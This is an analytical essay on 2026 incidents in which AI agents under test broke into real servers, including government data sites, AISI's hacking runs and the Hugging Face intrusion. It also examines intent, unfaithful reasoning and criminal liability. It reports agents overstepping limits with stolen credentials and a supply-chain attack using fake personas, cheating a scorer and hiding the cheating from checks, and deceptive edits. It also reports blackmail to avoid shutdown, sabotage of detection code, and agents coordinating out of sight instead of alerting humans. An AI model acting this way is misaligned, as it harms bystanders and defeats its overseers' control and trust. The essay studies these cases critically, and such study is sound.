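| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 attacks among 899 requests | Apparently failed |
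| US Department of Education | 17 June | School statistics | A crude attack among more than 200,000 requests | Failed |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Data on medicines | Probes that a firewall blocked, then a different server | Downloaded a file that was already public |

The search on the Education Department's site matches a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web research problems that Google published to test AI models. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student who reported race-related harassment or bullying. It seems that somebody was grading agents on their answers, and that at least one agent tried to trick a government database while looking for the answer. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

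In the clearest early case, on 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program of its own into a web address. A resourceful librarian might try the first two steps. Cable and colleagues found the third technique in thousands of later requests, and saw similar activity as recently as 16 September.

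The evidence about who ran these agents is stronger in some cases than in others. Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to anyone. In the Education Department case, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, although anyone could have added the tag. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged unexpected behaviour by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and the Census Bureau. The company said it had found no access to non-public information on those sites.

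The link to OpenAI's agents rests partly on an older discovery. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German wiki about programming as a message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the messages. A second Fortune article (2026) describes agents that searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to query an FBI database of crime statistics. This did little harm because the statistics were meant for the public, but the agents were using other people's keys.

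### A test with a known number of runs

These cases don't show how often AI agents act without permission, because none includes the total number of similar tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published that total for one set of tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet, aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

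Most of the acts were part of one sustained attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a freely available software project. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone who later installed the software. The model researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

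The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public opened a suspicious file, but in an isolated environment meant for such files. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation also reported cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of the attempts the two organisations described succeeded.

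Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's acts happened in the same run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. The last column below gives the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with each result, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised acts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
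| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The average of 8.2% describes none of the models well. Mythos 5 is probably more likely to overstep than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two were equally likely to do so, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of their ten problem runs only about 2% of the time.

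But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. If the runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would widen to 3.6% to 17.8%.

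Even a precise rate would not apply to the public's use of AI. AISI had given the agents open internet access and, as OpenAI did in its own tests, turned off the filters against hacking. AISI says that nobody can buy the models in this configuration. The agents' task was to attack computers, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not explain every case.

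The limits on the agents were also incomplete. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had previously thought that models did not need such instructions if their developers had trained them to behave well.

### The same behaviour in a simulation

Testers have also seen this behaviour in simulations, where it puts nobody at risk.

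*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells software security, draws on OpenAI's documentation of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. In independent tests, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on maintainers of open-source software. It created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it.

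A count of completed attacks in such tests would mix a model's inclination to attack with its skill:

Share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one completes 75% of its attempts and the other 25%, they complete attacks in 30% and 10% of runs, and the difference is entirely due to skill. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know whether such a difference comes from skill or from how often the models try, though a potential victim has little reason to care.

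Despite the simulated attacks, OpenAI describes Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI found it significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and Astra's behaviour in everyday work doesn't establish how it behaves in hacking exercises, or vice versa.

### Counting incidents

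The number of incidents depends partly on how they are counted. AISI's tests can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 acts. Anthropic counts four incidents but seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Anthropic's July cases separately, although the company disclosed them together. Lemieux and Abouzeid count 18 incidents, grouping all breaches of a particular rule by one agent or coordinated group into a single incident. By this method, the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents can count as one incident, and so can a single agent's minor breach.

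The recorded dates can also be unreliable. For the malicious PyPI package, the AI Incident Database (2026) substitutes 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement, for the date of the act. The earliest incident announced that day took place in April. A chart of such entries by month would show a misleading spike in misbehaviour in July because that is when a company looked for it.

Calculating a rate also requires a suitable total. Anthropic's first search found six problem runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. Much of this gap must come from the different conditions. Anthropic included every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, and searched for actual break-ins. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and also counted failed attempts.

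After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a tiny and meaningless rate, because in most of those records the model had no opportunity to reach outsiders. An automatic first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That number is also a poor total to divide by, since a web address in a record doesn't mean the agent could open it. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records, so Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge what its models had done.

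The total can be just as misleading for the attempts on government websites. A single research question may take hundreds of requests, so one crude attack among more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department can make attacks seem rarer than they are. The share of questions that led to an attack would be more informative, but only the operator of the agents could calculate it.

### What never becomes public

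The number of published cases depends on detection and disclosure as well as on the agents' behaviour:

Published cases = actual cases × share noticed × share of those disclosed

The many reports since July 2026 are partly due to companies searching their records, so they are weak evidence that agents suddenly got worse. Suppose agents commit 40 unauthorised acts in the spring and 40 in the summer. In the spring, people notice eight and disclose four of them. In the summer, companies search their records, notice 20 and disclose them all. Published cases rise fivefold although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

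Agents' own actions make some cases hard to notice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that on 14 June, agents set up a disposable email address and tried to register an account with urlquery.net. Users with an account can keep their requests private, so Cable and colleagues cannot rule out successful attacks that left nothing in the public records.

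Companies may also keep the cases they notice private. Reuters reported that OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' use of the German wiki until Reuters made it public (*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, The Straits Times). Willison quotes another Reuters report, based on four unnamed sources, that people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. Willison thought a cover-up would make no sense because the evidence was already on dozens of public websites.

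OpenAI also says that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour found during training or testing, particularly if it doesn't look like a traditional security incident. That is a reasonable defence in the case of an agent that leaves notes on a forgotten wiki, but a weaker one for the 12 weeks before Australia heard about the Medicare portal. The public record does not show for how much of that time OpenAI itself knew about the incident.

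The largest publicly reported count comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The complaint does not define a loss of control or give the number of tests, so the count is hard to interpret. If it means 80 events like the one on the Medicare portal, the public knows about only a small part of the problem. But 80 may be a low number for a company that runs agents by the tens of thousands if the count includes every time an agent opened a web page it should have left alone. Deciding between these readings would require detailed information about all the incidents OpenAI knows of, which the Attorney General alleges the company has refused to provide.

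Outside testers can fill some of these gaps, but only for models they receive. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

### Other developers and ordinary users

Most of the known cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, but this may reflect who searched and published more than whose agents behave worst. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists more recent cases from other developers. In a post of 14 October 2026, volunteers describe test runs in which xAI's Grok 4.5 and models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai tried to get past a registration requirement and checks meant to keep out bots. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt had succeeded. In two other October posts, about a jazz recording and historical newspapers, the volunteers could not tell which model was involved or who was running it.

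These cases again come from tests rather than customers' everyday tasks. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, because customers are not asking for a cyberattack and the usual filters are on. The absence of such a request is less reassuring given the attempts on public data providers, because those agents had not been told to attack anything either.

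Ordinary use is also harder for outsiders to examine. AISI could read every step of its 122 runs, but customers' sessions are private. A business whose agent has entered someone else's server without permission may not know, and if it does, it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. The server's owner sees only a series of odd requests from an unfamiliar address.

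## Were these acts malicious?

To tell whether an AI agent entered a stranger's server to get a file or to do damage, we need evidence of its aim and a definition of "aim" that fits software.

### Aims, means and side effects

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) rewrites the criminal law's levels of intent so that a court or a developer could apply them to a program. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can tell whether the result has occurred, expects that its action can cause the result, and aims for it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

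Two kinds of result count as intended even if nobody wants them for their own sake:

- A *means* is a result that the agent must bring about to reach its aim. Ashton gives the example of a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. An English court held in 1960 that he had intended to corrupt a public official.
- A *side effect* is a result that the agent doesn't need but expects. If the agent is almost certain that it will follow, the law calls the intent "oblique", and in some cases this is enough for murder.

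The standard example of oblique intent is a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Destroying the plane is the means, and the passengers' deaths are a side effect. Suppose the bomb works only one time in ten. When the bomber plants it, the deaths are unlikely:

P(deaths | bomb planted) = 0.1

But they are certain if the plan succeeds:

P(deaths | plane destroyed) = 1

Ashton uses the second probability, so a bomber can't escape a murder charge by using an unreliable bomb. Recklessness is one level of culpability below oblique intent.

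Malice, in the sense of aiming at harm or wrongdoing, is narrower than intent. Someone who bombs a plane may have nothing against the passengers and would be just as happy if they all missed the flight. Few people would excuse the bombing for that reason, so showing that an AI agent had no malice does not show that its conduct was innocent.

One part of the definition is too loose. When nobody can identify an agent's aim, Ashton would infer that it intended a result if it could have done something less likely to cause that result. This rule gives the right answer for a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head, but read literally, it also implies that everyone who drives to work intends to crash, since staying at home would have been safer. Evidence of the aim itself is a better guide to the incidents of 2026.

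### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Everyone who has investigated the attack thinks the agents were trying to pass their test. Hugging Face, in a summary that Schneier quotes, called the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat. It inferred that the agents expected to find the test's reference solutions on its platform. OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, similarly described models fixated on finding a solution.

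The explanation changed in August, when OpenAI and METR released new reports. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, the reports indicated that the agents had already cheated successfully and broke into Hugging Face to learn how to hide the cheating from a check that OpenAI was never going to run. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out itself, because it had the intruders' commands but not their written reasoning.

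METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every motive they found.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
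| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four motives per agent, so the competing explanations seem more compatible. None of the labels is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records to about 30%. METR did not check the labels in detail and thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

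OpenAI says in its report that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they put more reasoning into it (quoted in Reece, 2026, *OpenAI has published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack*). This may be less true of other models, since OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible to be persistent.

By Ashton's definitions, the agents intended the break-in, because they had to get into Hugging Face's systems to read what they hoped to find there. The company later had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but this was at most a side effect. METR gives no example of an agent estimating how much work the break-in would cause, so there is little basis for calling that result obliquely intended.

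The agents' interest in the attack also seems to have depended on whether it was useful. The agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big], which coordinated much of the earlier work, sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs in the test, so that it could swap those programs for easier ones. They found no connection, and it appeared to lose interest. An agent trying to do damage would have had no reason to lose interest, since the attackers still had their access. However, this is only one case, and the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of computing time.

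The agents misjudged what OpenAI would check when scoring them, but that does not make the attack the same kind of mistake as entering the wrong company's server by accident. They were right about who owned the servers, and many recorded that the servers were off limits.

### The agents that refused

METR describes one agent that declined to take part. In its reasoning, the agent identified another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious activity that it should avoid. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At most about 50 did not, and METR does not suggest that they all declined on principle.

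Other agents took part in the attack but ruled out some actions. One found a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, and held back from using it because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its other stolen credentials. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, using an email account it had found on a hacked machine, but first asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had asked obeyed.

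Far more often, agents noted that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. One wrote that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a person, this would be knowing wrongdoing. But it still isn't malice, because the agent tolerated breaking the rule but didn't aim to break it.

METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some dismissed the idea because reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

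The agents were remarkably helpful to one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. When one agent was reluctant to give up its remaining computing time, another told it that the information would save "hundreds", meaning hundreds of agents' test results. Training may explain part of this. OpenAI says that it let models delegate work to other agents in some training and test runs, and a researcher told METR that this kind of training could have led agents to treat messages on the board as instructions. An agent with that habit could do a lot of harm to outsiders without being hostile to them.

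### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Nearly all of this evidence about motive comes from text that the agents wrote before acting. In 2021, Ashton was hopeful that intent would be easier to establish in an algorithm than in a person, because people can look inside an algorithm and see what it predicted. Investigators can do this with a program that stores a probability for each outcome. A language model has no such entry to look up, so they rely on its written reasoning, which may leave out what led to the action.

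In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have missed something that affected the answer. The models were older and the questions much simpler than a break-in, so these rates can't be applied to the agents of 2026, but anyone reading those agents' reasoning faces the same problem.

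METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face records may be too charitable, because the AI model it relied on to read them often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it "isolated diagnostics". The first AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

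The agents' reasoning deserves some weight, because at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the scorer but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. One wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts at all. METR guesses that this is related to OpenAI's practice of trying not to train models on their reasoning. If developers did penalise what models write there, the reasoning might become less candid. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising visible reasoning made it less useful for monitoring.

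Actions are better evidence, especially if researchers can change one detail and run the agent again. For the Hugging Face attack, researchers could tell the agents that OpenAI did not check how they had obtained the flag, and see whether the agents still broke in. But METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

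### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic was able to run such experiments on its own models, and its explanation of its incidents changed. In July 2026, it treated them mainly as an operational failure, a misconfiguration that had left test machines online. In September, it also faulted the models for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that they should stop, which it calls biased reasoning.

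The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real companies, but not why they kept going as signs of a real target accumulated. The replays showed that even the research model's decision to spare a real company depended more on luck than on a rule. The misconfiguration also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk, which went beyond what an agent needs to do to find a flag.

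The same experiments are evidence against malice. Mythos 5 usually stopped if it had just read a reminder of which systems were in scope. A malicious program would have no reason to stop when it learned that its target was a bystander. The early version of Opus 4.6 is an even clearer case, because it repeatedly tried to abandon its task before it took over a stranger's machine.

Biased reasoning makes it harder to say what a model "believed". When its reasoning described a live company as part of a simulation, this may have been an honest error, or the model may have adopted that description because it allowed the task to continue. Similarly, a man who wants a bicycle can persuade himself that someone has abandoned it, and he will examine the lock less carefully than he would if he were thinking of buying it. Anthropic's label implies that the errors tended to favour continuing the task,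 and we would not expect that of honest errors.

### Blackmail and sabotage in the laboratory

In some experiments, models have come closer to malice than any agent in the Hugging Face attack. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek R1 in 79%. The blackmail mostly disappeared when the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with its goals.

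Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, blackmail works by frightening the victim. The threat is therefore a means, which counts as direct intent. Making the threat conditional on the executive's refusal may not excuse it. Ashton describes an American carjacker who argued that he would have killed the driver only if he had not got the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although other courts have sometimes accepted similar ones. Even so, the model's aim was to stay switched on, and hurting the executive was only a way to do so.

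The main objection is that the researchers built the scenario to produce this result. They put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of emails and ruled out less harmful options, so a model could have treated the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test.

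The reply is that the experiment was meant to test whether models would ever blackmail someone, not how often they do it at work, and a contrived situation is enough for that. The models also blackmailed less when they identified the situation as an exercise (6.5% compared with 55.1%), so it is unlikely that they were merely playing along. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the reply, because nobody designed the Hugging Face attack to force a choice and the agents could have given up at any time. But those incidents show agents trespassing to complete a task, which is weaker support for the claim that an agent would threaten a person to save itself.

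In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, the newest models did serious harm only when they said in their reasoning that the setting was fake, the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail study. The difference makes sense if attacking a fake company is the assignment in a hacking exercise, whereas blackmailing a fake executive looks like failing an ethics test. So models don't consistently behave better or worse when they think nobody real is involved.

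In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied where harmful aims might come from. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

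The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. It seems that a model trained to cheat against the rules learns more than how to cheat, perhaps that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training could produce something like malice by accident. However, the researchers chose tasks on which cheating was possible and gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in models that companies release. Nobody has shown that it happened to the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, and METR didn't investigate how their behaviour arose in training.

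### Harm without any intent

Pricing programs are at the other end of the scale. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated competing firms whose prices were set by simple learning programs. Each program saw past prices and learned from its own profits, and it had no way to send messages to its rival. The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from full competition to a perfect cartel:

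Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a cartel would earn over competing firms, at customers' expense. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 in a cartel, the programs earned it between $170 and $190. They had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and the two then gradually returned to the high price.

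Human managers who behaved like this would look guilty, but it is hard to find intent in the programs. The programs had no information about customers as people whom high prices might hurt. Programs of this kind learn which actions have been rewarded in which situations, not what those actions will cause, and Ashton points out that they may make no explicit prediction about the results. If a program does not predict that customers will be worse off, their loss is neither a means to its goal nor an expected side effect.

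We can also be much more confident in this explanation than in the one for the Hugging Face attack, because researchers can rerun the market thousands of times and inspect everything the programs have learned. Campedelli also mentions scandals over collusion between pricing algorithms in real markets, so the risk isn't confined to simulations. Customers can therefore lose money to what looks like a conspiracy even when nobody has agreed to fix prices.

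### Deviant or criminal?

Lemieux and Abouzeid want to call such systems "deviant" rather than "criminal" because of cases like these. They define deviance as a departure from a rule held by a particular audience, such as the user, the developer or the owner of an affected system, so the same act can be deviant to one audience and acceptable to another.

The explanation comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people improvise when a society presses a goal on them but blocks the approved ways of reaching it. He called this "innovation". The agents at OpenAI fit the pattern well, since their tasks were impossible and a shared repository offered another way. Merton's theory focuses on the blocked task and the open repository, both of which people can change, and it requires no claim about the agents' minds.

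Calling these acts "deviant" rather than "criminal" has drawbacks, however. In this theory, an agent that safely stops when given an impossible task is as much an innovator as one that uses a stolen password. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish the two by the means chosen, asking, for instance, whether the act was visible, within scope and open to challenge by a responsible person. That works for analysis, but in ordinary speech "deviant" suggests bad manners, and a company that has lost control of its servers would reasonably object to the word.

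The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of act that criminal law forbids, but nobody has shown that the agents had the state of mind needed for guilt. Calling the act criminal in kind, as Campedelli's classification allows, and the system deviant reflects both facts. It also keeps a developer from suggesting that, without a guilty machine, nothing serious happened.

### Does the absence of malice make victims safer?

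The absence of malice does limit some of the damage. The agents that had administrator-level access at Hugging Face left its public models alone, though a saboteur would have had good reason to corrupt them. An agent that attacks to finish a task may also stop once the task is done or the attack proves useless, whereas one that wanted to do harm would continue and choose the most harmful actions.

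But this restraint depends on what is useful to the agents. The attackers at Hugging Face did not need to corrupt a public model to learn about the scorer. If they had needed to, there is little reason to think that most of them would have stopped, since agents that noted an ethical problem went ahead anyway. The agents were not hostile to the company, but they had little concern for it.

Indifference also makes victims harder to predict. A malicious attacker usually has a reason to choose a target, such as money or a grudge, so a business can form some idea of who might want to harm it. One of Anthropic's victims had the same name as a fictional company and another ran a scanner that automatically installed a malicious package, so neither could have lowered its risk by giving people fewer reasons to attack it.

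Even if a malicious agent would do 20 times as much damage as an indifferent one, the indifferent agent is the greater danger to a business that is more than 20 times as likely to encounter it. Nobody has measured the difference in damage or in likelihood. In the 2026 intrusions whose motives investigators have studied most closely, those at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, the agents all appear to have been trying to finish a task.

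## Who answers for a crime that no person intended?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had little concern for the company, and no court can give them a reason to care. Punishment deters people because they have something to lose. A burglar who thinks it over will stay at home if

chance of conviction × cost of the punishment > value of the loot

An AI agent has no money, liberty or reputation of its own, so it has nothing to lose from punishment. Threatening it might even backfire. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the models mostly refrained from blackmailing an executive unless they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

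Deterrence therefore has to target the people who build, test and use agents. If they expect to pay for the damage, they have a reason to build a stronger sandbox or withhold a password. If nobody pays, outsiders are left with the damage from other people's experiments and have more reason to be afraid.

Holding someone responsible is harder when nobody intended the act. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that people are normally responsible only for what they control, and that the maker of a machine that learns does not fully control it because they cannot predict what it will do. On this view, unpredictability excuses the maker, but California's lawyers now use it as an accusation against OpenAI.

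### Hallevy's three models

In a 2010 article, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, the law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to assign criminal liability. They lead to quite different conclusions about who is liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

The *perpetration-via-another* model treats the AI as an innocent instrument, like a small child whom an adult sends into a shop to steal. The adult is guilty of the theft. The gangs that used Claude to steal data fit this model well, because they wanted the thefts and used an agent to carry them out. Nobody could be convicted under this model for the attack on Hugging Face, because someone at OpenAI would have had to want the break-in, and the agents had instructions to use only the flaw named in each task.

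The *natural and probable consequence* model adapts a rule about accomplices. If a gang plans a bank robbery and one member shoots a guard, the driver waiting outside may have to answer for the death, because shootings are a likely result of armed robbery. Hallevy's example with a machine is an autopilot programmed to protect the mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him.

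Under Hallevy's model, programmers who planned a crime answer for the machine's further crime as if they had intended it. Programmers who planned no crime, but should have foreseen what happened, are guilty only if the offence can be committed by negligence. OpenAI's staff were running a lawful test, so they belong to the second group. Many legal systems punish causing death by negligence, but few punish negligent computer intrusion. Under this model, the staff might have been convicted if the agents had shut down a hospital and a patient had died, but they probably wouldn't be convicted because the agents copied source code.

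Under the *direct liability* model, the AI itself is guilty if it performs the act and has the required state of mind. Hallevy defines "knowledge" thinly, roughly as taking in facts and processing them, which a machine can do. He accepts that software can't hate anybody but points out that few offences require hatred. Many of the agents recorded that Hugging Face's servers were off limits but went in anyway to get information, so they would probably be guilty on his definitions. Anyone who thinks a guilty mind requires more than this will reject the model.

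Hallevy does not treat the models as rivals. Convicting an agent would leave its developer's own liability where it was.

### Should courts punish the AI itself?

Hallevy also adapts human punishments to software, with deletion in place of the death penalty and a period out of use in place of prison. By that measure, OpenAI has already imprisoned the research model that most of the attackers ran on, since it shut the model down and encrypted it. But the other attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use. A court would have to decide whether the offender was the model, the 700 or so running copies that took part, or only the few that found the way in.

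The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch make the fullest case for punishing AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that when no person is to blame for a crime, convicting the AI could still express society's condemnation and show victims that the wrong done to them counts. It could also put pressure on developers, who would lose a valuable model. They reply to the objection that software has no mind by arguing that companies don't have one either, yet courts convict them.

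The comparison with companies is helpful but incomplete. When a court fines a company, the shareholders lose money and can replace the managers, but a model owns nothing that a court could take. Lawmakers could require each agent to have a fund for compensating victims, but its developer or user would have to provide the money, so the fund would amount to compulsory insurance.

A fine punishes a developer more accurately than deleting its model does. A court can match a fine to the harm, whereas the loss from deletion depends on what the model was worth. Deleting an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell might cost the company little, but deleting GPT-5.6 Sol would punish every customer who had built something on it.

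The argument about victims also looks weak in the one case we can check. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. He did not ask anyone to condemn the agents.

Convicting a model could also help people avoid blame. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". Abbott and Sarch prefer smaller changes to existing law, because punishing AI would require giving it some form of legal personhood. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests they were wrong, and an operator can already switch off a dangerous agent without a trial.

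### What a federal prosecutor would have to prove

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It contains several offences, and the ones closest to the attack on Hugging Face require different states of mind:

| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information from a computer without authorisation | Intentional access | No damage needed |
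| Sending code or commands that cause damage | Knowing transmission | Intentional |
| Causing damage by unauthorised access, more serious form | Intentional access | Reckless |
| Causing damage by unauthorised access, less serious form | Intentional access | None required |

Recklessness is enough in only one row, and only for the damage. The access must still be intentional. That row covers a hacker who deliberately enters a server and recklessly crashes it. It does not cover a company that recklessly lets its agents out, even if they then enter a server, unless the agents' intention counts as the company's.

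Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks intent would be hard to establish. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, he says there is no sign that the companies told their agents to enter other networks. Even if an agent acts intentionally in some sense, he expects it would be hard to attribute that intent to its developer.

Ryan Calo, the law professor who wrote about the Random Darknet Shopper, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He told The Straits Times that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. This is stricter than the usual test for recklessness. A jury might well find that OpenAI's employees knew of a serious risk, given the warnings they had seen by July, but it would be hard to show they were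 nearly certain that agents would break into another company.

Michael Zweiback, a former head of a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is less sceptical. According to the Los Angeles Times, he thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. He may be thinking of statutes other than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which offers little basis for prosecuting the access itself.

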